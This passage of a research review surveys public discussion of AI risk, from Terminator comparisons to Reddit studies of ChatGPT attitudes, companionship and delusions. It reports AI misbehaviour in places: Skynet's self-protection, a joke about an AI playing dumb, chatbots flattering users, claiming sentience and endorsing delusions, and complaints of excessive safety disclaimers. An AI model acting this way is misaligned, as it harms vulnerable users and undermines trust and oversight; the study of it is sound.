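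skluug thought that the honest answer was yes. The case for worrying about AI, in this view, needs only two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The Terminator films contain both. skluug also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for protecting the Earth from asteroids, and asked why people concerned about AI would throw away a similar advantage.

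The most common complaint about the Terminator comparison was that it suggests AI would be malicious. Podcast host Sam Harris had called spontaneously malicious AI a "cartoon fear" in a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about AI catastrophe long before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky agreed, and was annoyed that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article. skluug replied that the critics were thinking of the wrong film. An AI in *The Matrix* compares humanity to a plague, but Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, acts to protect itself.

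skluug gave more ground on other points. Time travel is absurd, though nobody who asks about Terminator is asking about that. The films also show a roughly fair fight, whereas a machine far more intelligent than people would probably win easily, so the comparison may understate the danger. And some researchers expect a different kind of catastrophe, in which society comes to rely on AI systems and collapses when they fail. skluug suspected, however, that many people reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. This could backfire if they promise something unlike Terminator and go on to describe machines that exterminate humanity.

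Yglesias took up the argument in April and added a political one. In *Terminator 2* the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third film shows that they only delayed it. He considered this realistic, because the American military would not stop such research while Russia and China continued theirs. Asimov's Laws would not help either, since armies want machines that can kill people. On this reading, the danger comes from rivalry between governments as well as from the machine's motives, which fits the model in which AI fails because of its owners' greed or haste.

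Yglesias also answered AI researchers who blamed the Terminator films for misplaced fears. A BBC article had pointed out that current systems could play board games but were a long way from controlling a body. He called this a red herring, because Skynet does its damage by launching missiles.

Yglesias conceded that the nuclear attack in the Terminator films happens off screen, while androids and gunfights take up most of the films. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that comparing AI risk to Terminator would therefore teach people to look for the danger in robot bodies and to expect a war that humans could win. They also warned that busy officials might stop listening at the mention of a film. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried instead that stories about superintelligence distract the public from more pressing problems.

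Readers of Slow Boring did not all adopt the comparison that Yglesias recommended:

- One had learned more from the paperclip thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI turns all matter into paper clips. This is a pure goal-pursuer.
- Another preferred the international ban on advanced AI in William Gibson's novels, where a Swiss institution called the Turing Registry enforces it.
- A third thought that self-driving cars would kill people on a large scale long before killer robots did, and wanted the money spent on that problem.
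- A fourth brought up the 2004 film of *I, Robot*, where most people had probably first heard of the Three Laws and seen a story driven by the contradictions between them.

Yglesias had also asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, to assess the films, and its essay supported his view. A reader made a similar request and got an essay that described the films as inaccurate. Such experiments were still a curiosity at the end of an article about Terminator, and neither man treated GPT-3's answers as evidence about the danger of AI.

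Neither side measured how audiences react. Carpenter and Young's experiment gives some reason to doubt both, since the label "killer robots" neither frightened the public into opposing the weapons nor made the concern seem too silly to share. But this result may not apply to extinction from AI, because many people already found autonomous weapons plausible and may not think the same of extinction.

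### Two forum threads

Ordinary forum users are less concerned with public relations. In the thread *Fearing AI*, Isopod asked users of Physics Forums, a science discussion site, whether they feared AI and how a truly sentient robot would think. Isopod suggested that people fear AI because it may reflect the worst of human nature. The thread grew to 570 posts and continued across the launch of ChatGPT. Posts 75 and 105 give the current year as 2022, posts 151 to 200 have no dates and don't mention ChatGPT, and posts from 541 onwards discuss it.

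The thread was in the site's science fiction section, where a moderator ruled a request for articles off topic because "we are talking about fiction, not fact". Even so, the opening post and posts 61 to 105, 151 to 200 and 541 to 570 contain only four mentions of Skynet, two of them in quotations from earlier posts. Asimov appears once in these posts, as an adjective ("asimovian"), and HAL and the Cylons do not appear.

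On Tildes, a smaller discussion site, 13 comments respond to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. The comments are also undated, but the opening one mentions ChatGPT. Nobody in the thread names Terminator, Asimov or the Cylons. The table lists the main uses of fiction in both threads.

| Thread | Reference | What the commenter does with it | Use |
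|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Forums, 2022 | Skynet | Calls it terrifying because it controls nuclear weapons and military robots | Evidence |
| Physics Forums, 2022 | *Star Trek* | Suggests that a clever AI would play dumb until the "ugly bags of water" relaxed | Joke |
| Physics Forums, posts 151–200 | Skynet | Allows that it might exist, but expects it to be fighting other AIs too | Evidence, with a joke |
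| Physics Forums, posts 151–200 | Skynet | Says that its armies are not marching, and worries about faulty face recognition instead | Dismissal |
| Physics Forums, posts 151–200 | *Enthiran*, an Indian film | Finds it believable that a robot turns evil because somebody programs it to | Evidence |
| Physics Forums, after ChatGPT | Skynet | Compares current hardware to the brain of a minnow | Dismissal |
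| Tildes, after ChatGPT | "Sort by Controversial", a 2018 short story | Treats statements that set people against each other as the real risk | Evidence |
| Tildes, after ChatGPT | *Universal Paperclips*, a game | Can't understand why people take its scenario so seriously | Dismissal |
| Tildes, after ChatGPT | A comic from the web series *XKCD* | Expects governments and companies to use AI to silence dissent | Evidence |

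Even the commenter who found Skynet terrifying thought the danger depended on what people had connected the system to, and did not mention its motives. The post is as much about careless owners as about a rebellious machine. In the commenter's view, an AI that only kept the trains on time would be fairly safe if it had the right goals.

Posters also used real malfunctions as reference points, sometimes to make AI look dangerous and sometimes to make it look harmless. In Isopod's thread, a poster cited self-driving cars that had hit the side of a stopped lorry without braking, and wondered what else such a system might fail to see. The poster used this failure to argue for a more alarming possibility, a mind that people could not understand. After ChatGPT, another user in the thread posted a clip in which an automatic camera at a football match kept mistaking a man's head for the ball, and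 joked that humanity was still safe for a few years.

The later part of that thread mostly concerns consciousness. One poster argued that ChatGPT only rehashes information and makes no decisions, while others debated whether anyone could tell if a machine felt something. Many of the 2022 posts were already about whether a dangerous machine would need a sense of self, and a chatbot that could talk about feelings gave the participants a new example for that argument.

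The Tildes commenters wrote more about what AI does to people. One feared that language models would make the average person worse at judging information. The opening commenter summarised Lee's criticism of three habits of film plots: inventions that transform the world overnight, a single villain, and machines with desires. They liked the essay but noted that it did not fully address misuse or instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hawking's point about survival and resources.

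These threads illustrate how people use fiction, but they aren't a sample that can establish a trend away from Skynet and towards everyday harms. The two sites have different members, and Lee's headline cast doubt on film plots before anyone on Tildes replied. Physics Forums users had also worried about deepfakes, convincing fake videos made with AI, in 2022.

In a third forum thread, *AI*, a poster described the stories as a cause of the danger, a use that the table does not cover. The poster argued that a hostile takeover will happen because people have imagined it from the beginning and so "wrote the plot" for the machines.

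### Counting the references

Several published studies come close to measuring whether commenters now cite these stories more or less often than before ChatGPT. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) classifies 115 fictional AI systems but doesn't examine what the public writes about the fiction. The YouTube comments that Vlachos and Tan studied, which included the word "Skynet", date from years before ChatGPT's launch. Nader and colleagues asked their respondents to describe AI in one word, and 11% named a future technology, often a fictional AI such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Repeating that question would give a rough before-and-after comparison of survey answers, but not of comments.

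The evidence about the Cylons is even thinner. After ChatGPT's release, Program Den, a newcomer to LessWrong, argued that authoritarian governments were a more concrete danger than computer programs running amok, because the latter had not happened yet and there was no history of "mentats or cylons or borg". Program Den mentioned the Cylons to dismiss the danger from programs, and the list departs from the plots, since the mentats in Frank Herbert's *Dune* are humans trained to replace forbidden computers. One remark cannot show a trend, and LessWrong is not a lay community.

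A proper count would follow the same lay forums for perhaps two years before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Researchers would search for the names and their variants, including "Judgment Day", "Three Laws" and "BSG", short for *Battlestar Galactica*. They would then remove comments that only discuss the films, and unrelated matches such as "HAL", which programmers also use as an abbreviation. Human coders would mark each remaining reference as evidence, joke or dismissal and, where the comment allows, record the kind of AI failure it describes. The results would need to give both the number of references and their share of the discussion, with separate figures for people who had posted before the launch.

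Detecting a change in how often people mention rare names requires very large collections of comments. If one comment about AI in 10,000 mentioned the Cylons, a million comments from each period would contain about 100 mentions. A fall from 100 to 50 would be hard to explain by chance, but a fall to 90 could easily be noise. New films and series would also affect the counts, since a new *Battlestar Galactica* would increase mentions of the Cylons whatever people thought about AI. Researchers could partly correct for this by tracking the same names in comments unrelated to AI. They would also need to continue the count past the first wave of interest in ChatGPT, since science fiction was still a theme in newspaper comments in 2026.

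## Reddit communities across the ChatGPT launch

Researchers who studied Reddit around the launch of ChatGPT mostly sorted comments by topic or attitude, not by the stories people cited. Only some of their datasets include comments from before the launch. The others begin at the launch, so they can't be used to compare comments before and after it.

### The first six months

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between the launch and 8 June 2023. They searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" and "AI", then ran a topic model, which produced 232 topics. They named the ten largest after reading the words typical of each.

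The researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. The last column of the table shows whether positive or negative labels were more common.

| Topic | Comments | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and intelligence of AI | 1,488 | Negative |
| AI in gaming and strategy | 1,424 | Positive |
| Models and how to prompt them | 1,150 | Positive |
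| OpenAI and the AI industry | 1,112 | Negative |
| GPT models and their uses | 965 | Positive |
| Potential impact of AI on society | 893 | Positive |
| Training of language models | 771 | Negative |
| Art and creativity | 745 | Negative |
| Artificial general intelligence and GPT | 701 | Positive |
| Job automation | 581 | Negative |

The largest topic, with less than 5% of the comments, was the old argument about whether a machine can have an inner life. To illustrate mistrust of AI, Qi and colleagues quote a commenter who thought GPT-4 could relay information without understanding it, and who called AI "just another marketing buzzword". Someone with this view has little reason to fear a machine uprising, so the topic's negative leaning may reflect doubt about AI's abilities rather than fear.

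Other commenters worried about lost jobs, privacy, false information and the use of artists' work without their consent. One wrote that AI meant "the end of reliably documented events", so people could no longer assume that any authority had their interests at heart. This comment belonged to the topic on AI's impact on society, where positive comments outnumbered negative ones.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Two researchers labelled 200 comments by hand and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.63). GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.7 against their final labels. F1 penalises both missed and false labels, and a perfect match scores 1. A small difference between positive and negative comments on a topic could therefore be due to labelling errors.

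Users of technology forums concentrated on how the models work, while users of r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a stock-trading forum, were more interested in social effects such as unemployment. Qi and colleagues also concluded that the technology forums were more polarised, because comments there contained more words expressing positive emotion and more expressing negative emotion. They compared seven technology forums with three others, using a program that counts words in categories such as these.

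The differences were small. The program's scores are percentages of all words, so the gap of 0.10 for negative emotion amounts to about one extra word in a thousand. The gap for positive emotion was about half as large, and the evidence for it was weaker.

Jiebo Luo, who led the research, told the University of Rochester that the polarisation probably came from commenters' personal knowledge of the issues. Luo pointed to a similar split among famous people in the field, with Geoffrey Hinton very pessimistic and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman far more optimistic. But the researchers compared forums and did not test commenters' knowledge. The technology group may also have been polarised because it combined forums with opposite leanings, which would produce a divided group even if members of each forum largely agreed with one another. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity,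 r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, while the reverse was true on r/technology and r/aiwars, where people argue about AI art.

The comparison group is not a good sample of the general public either, because it included r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog with close ties to LessWrong. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in two of the three non-technology forums, r/slatestarcodex and r/Futurology, although the university's article describes comments across the three as tending to treat AI as a force for good.

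### What people meant by trust and risk

Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT*, compared discussion from December 2022, January 2023 and January 2024 to see which words people used in similar ways. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to words so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar lists.

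The researchers compared these lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers in two lists, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each word had only two numbers, the first for technical contexts and the second for social ones. "Security" is (5, 0), "fairness" is (0, 5), and in the first month "trust" is (4, 3). All three arrows have length 5. The similarity of "trust" to "security" is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8, and its similarity to "fairness" is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. If "trust" has moved to (3, 4) a year later, the two similarities swap, and "trust" is closer to "fairness". Real embeddings usually have hundreds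 of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

Gefen and colleagues found that people first discussed ChatGPT mostly in terms typical of any new information technology, and that attention later moved partly to its impact on society. The words associated with "trust" at first included privacy, risk and security, but later shifted towards vulnerability, justice, equity and fairness. For "risk", the researchers reported only a "somewhat corresponding shift", so the evidence of a change in meaning is clearer for "trust".

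Such a shift does not show whether people thought ChatGPT was fair, because comments calling it fair and comments calling it unfair use the surrounding words in much the same way. "Vulnerability" is also ambiguous, since in computing it often means a security flaw. The first month was already after the launch, when people would naturally discuss ChatGPT mainly as a new product.

Some of the same researchers got a different impression from a larger collection of posts. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, written between the launch and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample for trust or distrust in generative AI, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. The model classified 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and the rest neither. Trust remained somewhat more common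 than distrust over time, although distrust rose around an OpenAI developer event in late 2023.

People mostly judged the systems on whether they worked. The most common grounds for distrust were unreliability and incompetence, as in a post complaining that GPT-4 no longer followed instructions. Ethical grounds for trust, such as integrity, remained marginal throughout. The two studies measured different things, which could explain why this seems to conflict with the shift towards justice and fairness. A complaint that GPT-4 ignores instructions expresses distrust without using the word "trust", while people who use the word may be thinking about broader questions.

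Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* cautions that social media may encourage people to report immediate experiences and leave ethical concerns implicit. Its data also contains only posts that open a discussion, so it may miss wider objections that people raise in the replies.

Attitudes towards ChatGPT may have improved as people got used to it. *Public perception and social acceptance of ChatGPT among Redditors* (2026) compared posts and comments from three points in time and found that opinion was slightly negative soon after launch but gradually became more positive. Redditors may still have worried about AI in general, since people can like a chatbot and dislike what the technology might do to their profession.

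### Fear of losing work

Reddit users worried about automation long before ChatGPT, so their posts can be compared before and after its launch. In *AI as a threat?* (2025), Ton studied 72 forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters, using text from 2009 to 2024. The study treats apprehension and enthusiasm as separate attitudes, since the same person can fear replacement and still find AI useful. Many people worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly used AI at work and were generally willing to adapt.

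People in professions that often use mathematics and problem-solving showed less concern about displacement, while those in professions centred on teaching and selling talked more about ways to use AI. These associations don't show that mathematical ability makes people less afraid. The first group may be more used to software taking over parts of their work.

Ton also used the synthetic control method to examine the effect of ChatGPT's launch. This method estimates what would have happened without an event by taking a weighted average of cases that the event did not affect. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average closely follows the affected case before the event. Any gap between the two afterward is the estimated effect.

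Suppose that every month until November 2022, the share of comments about AI taking jobs on a copywriters' forum equaled the average of the shares on a plumbers' forum and a firefighters' forum. A year later, the share is 10% among copywriters, 3% among plumbers and 1% among firefighters. The average for plumbers and firefighters is 2%, so the estimated effect on copywriters is 8 percentage points.

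Ton's results support the view that the launch changed how people in these professions saw AI. However, the method requires comparison groups that the launch didn't affect, and these are hard to find for ChatGPT. Plumbers and firefighters saw the same news as everyone else. If the launch made them more worried too, the estimate for copywriters would be too low. The method also can't easily separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4.

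*In GPT we trust* (Fodor and Boncz, 2026) analysed Reddit comments on AI and work from January 2013 to January 2024. It found that the discussion of jobs had changed too, moving from fear of complete automation towards augmentation, in which people use AI to do their own jobs better. After the launch, commenters also expressed more surprise and optimism about what generative AI could do.

The earlier topics followed the technology and news of their time. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the economy and business*, Boncz (2026) describes how talk of self-driving cars peaked in 2015, when an automated car crossed the United States, and talk of AI replacing doctors peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic. Discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, usually grew when governments tested the idea.

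The choice of discussions may have influenced the apparent move towards augmentation. The researchers selected 37 forums by hand and excluded those that dealt only with specific uses of ChatGPT, so requests for help with prompts do not explain the change. But they included discussions of how AI was transforming particular industries, partly to collect workers' own accounts, and people still employed and using AI are well placed to give them. The topic model also put about three quarters of the 114,377 comments into a single general topic, which leaves much less evidence about the more specific topics.

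A much larger study of the period after the launch had similar results. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used language models to analyse 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from December 2022 to July 2024. It found reports of lost jobs, but also of workers using AI to improve their skills or moving into new roles.

### Creative communities and Reddit's access charges

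Many artists encountered generative AI before ChatGPT, since the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out in the summer of 2022. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed 80 subreddits for art, design and AI tools from April 2022 to February 2025. They coded 900 conversations by hand and used a language model to sort 122,506. The model chose the right category for 81% of the conversations in a hand-coded test set.

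More than half of the conversations about AI were about how to use the tools. Between October and December 2022, around ChatGPT's launch, conversations about ethics and responsible use grew from 70 to 276, and their share of AI conversations rose from 4.3% to 8.3%. Conversations about what AI could and could not do grew even more, from 17 to 285, and their share rose by 7.5 percentage points.

Another possible cause besides ChatGPT was Lensa AI, an app that turned users' photographs into "magic avatars". It became popular that December and started arguments about originality and credit for artists. Some of the growth also came from r/ChatGPT, which was among the 80 subreddits but did not exist in October. The established art forums may therefore have changed less than the total did.

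The number of conversations fell sharply in the spring of 2023, after Reddit announced charges for its API, the interface through which other programs access the site. The prices put pressure on independent Reddit apps to close, and users protested. Between April and June, monthly conversations about ethics fell from 411 to 196, and those about AI's abilities fell by more than 65%. Conversations about using tools fell by a smaller proportion, from 3,148 to 2,052, so their share rose by 1.6 percentage points.

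The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 came out during the same period, so a researcher who compared April with June might conclude that interest in ethics had halved just as famous scientists were warning about extinction. Because Liu and colleagues obtained their data through Reddit's official programme for researchers, the fall probably reflects less activity rather than a failure to collect comments. Even so, a dispute over apps could easily hide the statement's effect.

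Later increases often followed specific events. Conversations about ethics rose from 147 in December 2023 to 216 in February 2024, after someone misused the voice generator ElevenLabs to imitate President Joe Biden.

### New arguments, old arguments and extinction

People had feared replacement and debated machine consciousness long before ChatGPT, but more of them could now argue from experience. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that personal use was the most common reason for both trust and distrust, well ahead of reports from experts or the media. In 2014, Twitter users had mostly relied on famous people's warnings about machines that did not exist. A Reddit user in 2023 could ask ChatGPT to do part of their job and judge the result. This gave people better evidence about errors and lost work than about extinction, which they could not test this way.

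Daily use also created worries that would have made little sense before. Zaman, Joshi and Wu (2025) studied 426 posts and 1,900 comments about the privacy of what people type into ChatGPT, including requests for health advice. Online privacy was already a concern, but few people had told an AI system so much about themselves before. Some users in the creative forums complained instead that the companies' safety precautions were too strict. One said that standard disclaimers took up as much as two thirds of ChatGPT's answers to creative writing requests.

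Extinction was at most a small part of this discussion. It was not among the ten largest topics that Qi and colleagues found, though those topics cover only 29% of the comments, and the researchers stopped collecting comments nine days after the extinction statement. Liu and colleagues hand-coded 93 conversations about ethics. The largest group, 36 conversations, was about the effects of AI on jobs, creative work and education, and another 17 were about misuse and safety measures. The rest were about bias, copyright, comparisons with humans, privacy and company policy.

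The closest category in the trust study is "malevolence", the belief that AI has harmful or malicious intent. Pessianzadeh and colleagues call it rare, but their software found it in 10,303 posts, about one in six of the posts expressing distrust. That figure is uncertain because human annotators often disagreed about the category. In the hand-labelled sample, at least one annotator saw malevolence in 332 posts, but a majority did in only 60.

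Malevolence also only partly captures the fear of losing control. It covers fear of a machine that rebels against people but not of one that harms them while pursuing a goal, and none of the study's other grounds for distrust describes that second fear well. Comments about extinction could also be scattered among broad topics such as AI's impact on society. These studies therefore show that extinction was not a leading subject in the forums they covered, but not how many people feared it.

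## Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

On r/ChatGPT, where users argue about the chatbot, Dai and colleagues tracked 86 topics across about 137,000 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They studied only the posts that open a discussion, so they would not have counted an argument about extinction in the replies to an unrelated post. They also left out posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

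### From posts to trends

To find the subjects, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numbers representing each post's meaning. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. This one had 128 internal units but could use only four for any one post. Because of that limit, it rebuilds its input best if each unit stands for something that recurs in many posts, such as login trouble or songwriting. Posts with more votes and comments counted more in training.

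The units have no names at first, so the language model GPT-4.1 mini read some posts that activated each unit strongly and some that did not, and suggested descriptions that fitted only the first group. The researchers kept the best of three suggestions. The same model then checked every post against the descriptions three times, answering yes or no, and the majority answer counted. A post about privacy in therapy can count under both privacy and therapy, so the shares do not add up to 100%. The researchers told the model to answer no when uncertain, so it may have missed fears that people only hinted at.

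Dai and colleagues used two tests to find changes over time. In the first, they fitted a straight line to each subject's daily share, smoothed over 30 days, and checked whether it rose or fell by more than 10% over the period. With 86 subjects and the usual 5% threshold, about four could pass by chance, so they also applied a correction that requires a p-value below 0.05/86, or about 0.0006.

The second test looks for dates on which a trend bends. It describes the share of a subject on day *t* as

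λ(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of a model release, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. Before the release, the "max" term is zero. Suppose a subject's share stays at 1% until GPT-4o comes out in May 2024 and then grows by 0.1 percentage points a month, reaching 2% ten months later. A single bend in May 2024 describes this. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and called a bend stable if it appeared in at least half of them.

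The trend lines could bend only at the dates of twelve OpenAI releases. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 was not one of those releases, so if it changed what people posted, the method would either have missed the change or placed it at a nearby release. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the releases caused the bends, and they note that straight lines describe brief surges of interest poorly.

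### What people posted about less and more

The table lists the subjects most relevant to risk. "Uncertain" marks a trend that passed the ordinary threshold but not the corrected one.

| Subject | January 2023 | November 2025 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% | Down |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% | Down |
| Ethical, legal or copyright concerns | 2.3% | 0.7% | Down |
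| Bias in ChatGPT's answers | 1.6% | 0.5% | Down, uncertain |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) | Down, uncertain |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% | None clear |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% | Up |
| Hallucinations | 0.2% | 1.4% | Up |
| Failure to follow instructions | 1.5% | 4.2% | Up, uncertain |
| Frustration or hatred about product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% | Up, uncertain |

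Comparing two single months can exaggerate a change. Privacy concerns more than tripled between January 2023 and November 2025, but the line fitted to the whole period rose by only 70%. A single straight line describes anger at product updates badly, because the fitted trend is flat until 2025 and then climbs steeply. This bend appeared in all 100 resamples.

Posts about collapse and existential threats were never common. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, 1.9% is two or three posts and 1.3% is one or two. The fitted trend rises in early 2023, falls, recovers slowly and turns down again after April 2025, which is why the table gives that month's figure. Two of these bends barely passed the stability test, with 54 and 50 out of 100 resamples. Overall, the fitted trend fell by only about 9%. These data show no wave of extinction fear on r/ChatGPT, but the subject did not disappear as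 ChatGPT became familiar.

### Has familiarity reduced worry?

Dai and colleagues explain many of these changes as domestication, a term from science and technology studies for the way a strange new device becomes part of everyday life. People first ask what it is and what it might become. Later they take it for granted and mostly talk about it when it breaks.

In January 2023, 61% of the forum's requests for help asked how to use ChatGPT or for some other guidance, compared with 26% in November 2025. The share about ChatGPT not working as expected grew from 17% to 32%. Early users also compared ChatGPT to Google's search engine more often than later users did. Mentions of Google search fell from 2.0% of posts to 0.6%.

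Domestication explains why speculation declined, but people did not necessarily worry less. People can stop posting about a worry because they no longer feel it, or because they no longer think it worth a post. The second effect can be large. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, though people presumably did not give up programming with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest that such uses became routine, and that some of the discussion moved to specialised forums. The same could have happened to discussion of copyright, or of what happens when AI surpasses people.

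The share of posts making predictions about the future fell by more than two thirds, while posts about societal impacts and risks stayed at about the same level. Privacy concerns grew, which the researchers connect with people telling ChatGPT more about themselves. People seem to have speculated less without becoming less worried, which suggests that familiarity did not calm them generally. Some may now think less about AI's distant future and more about who can read their conversations.

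The share of posts that use the word "bot" or "chatbot" fell from 3.0% to 1.3%, since most people came to write "ChatGPT" instead. Among the posts that did use either word, the share discussing psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025, while the share about building or improving chatbots fell from 17% to 9%. Dai and colleagues suggest that people increasingly used "bot" or "chatbot", which are more distant than "ChatGPT", when they wanted to raise a concern.

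The numbers behind this shift are small, with only 2,446 such posts in three years. At the average rate of posting, a rise from 1% to 24% means going from about one post a month to about a dozen. Nearly half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' four groups. Dai and colleagues say that discussion of emotional effects was not a substantial topic on the forum as a whole. The shift is good evidence that a new worry appeared, but not that most users shared it.

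### Attachment, therapy and sentience

Far more people posted about their own emotional use of ChatGPT than about its effects on others.

| Subject | January 2023 | Later level | Stable bend upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |
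| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025) | None |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | None |

Posts about attachment and therapy began to increase almost as soon as GPT-4o came out. Posts about sentience increased later, after OpenAI released a more natural voice mode, but not enough to show a clear trend over the whole three years. GPT-4o may not be the only cause of these increases, because OpenAI had also given ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in April 2024.

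Most posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist did not also discuss it as a companion. There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 about both. Excluding those 364, one in five therapy posts described how ChatGPT had improved the writer's life, and 3.5% raised privacy, compared with 0.4% of companionship posts. Among companionship posts, 6.6% complained of a recent drop in quality. Companionship posts were also 3.5 times as likely as the average post to discuss sentience, though only 6.2% did.

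In the examples that Dai and colleagues composed from real posts on sentience, the supposedly conscious machine is affectionate, unlike the resentful rebel of older depictions. In one, a user reports that ChatGPT first denied having feelings, then seemed to discover its self-awareness and said it cared. In another, a user asks whether anyone else's ChatGPT is claiming to be alive. The researchers did not count how many such posts expressed fear, expressed delight or were jokes. But believing that a machine has a mind need not lead to fear of a revolt, as viewers had already shown by pitying Boston Dynamics' robot dog.

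The belief can now also come from conversations with a chatbot, not only from films. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient, and that in all but one participant's logs the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages.

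Some people were seriously harmed in connection with such conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, their relatives and their friends had sent to a support group. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102. In 50, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Most of the reports that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025.

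That timing roughly matches the peak of attachment and sentience posts on r/ChatGPT, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But the support group collected its reports from August 2025 onwards, and people may be more likely to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues could not verify the accounts, which they say do not show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure does not establish a cause either.

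This kind of harm fits awkwardly into the six failure models. One could blame a faulty tool, since a good assistant would not endorse a delusion, or an owner that built a product to please. But nothing seems broken to the user. The chatbot is patient and agreeable, and the damage may build up over months. A user who checks answers only for factual errors could miss it.

Dai and colleagues also tested how early the trend could have been noticed by simulating a monitor that received posts day by day and raised an alert when a subject grew significantly beyond its earlier level. It flagged the growth of therapy posts in late October 2024. Some newspapers were already covering chatbot therapy by then, but the first press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT that the researchers found dates from May 2025. In 2014, Twitter users had begun to express fear of AI after famous people warned about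 it. This time, ordinary users described using chatbots for therapy months before it became a public issue, though many of them were recommending it.

### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. In 1,332 of the 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT over the following week, users expressed anger at the new version, said they missed the old one or complained of lost conversations. At least 406 of these posts (30%) involved emotional engagement. A study by OpenAI's economics team had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign that usage figures understate how much such conversations matter to people. The gap is also partly due to people attached to GPT-4o having the most reason to post that week.

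On X, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) coded 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% expressed dependence on it for work, with some posts expressing both. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent the protesters better than users in general. Many protesters objected mainly to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

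Users of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, had similar complaints. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combined posts from the forum with a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Participants found new models and new safety restrictions more disruptive than public opinion or the views of friends and family. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, but announced that outside programs would lose access to it in February 2026. Users then called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless".

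These people blame the owner for the danger, as in the failure model of greed or haste, but they see the machine as a fellow victim. In one post that Lai reproduces, a user asks others not to hate GPT-5, because it is not to blame for OpenAI's greed. To them, the safety restrictions that someone worried about delusions would welcome are part of the harm. They complained that the company could switch the machine off so easily, which is close to the opposite of fearing a loss of control.

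### Reactions to other releases

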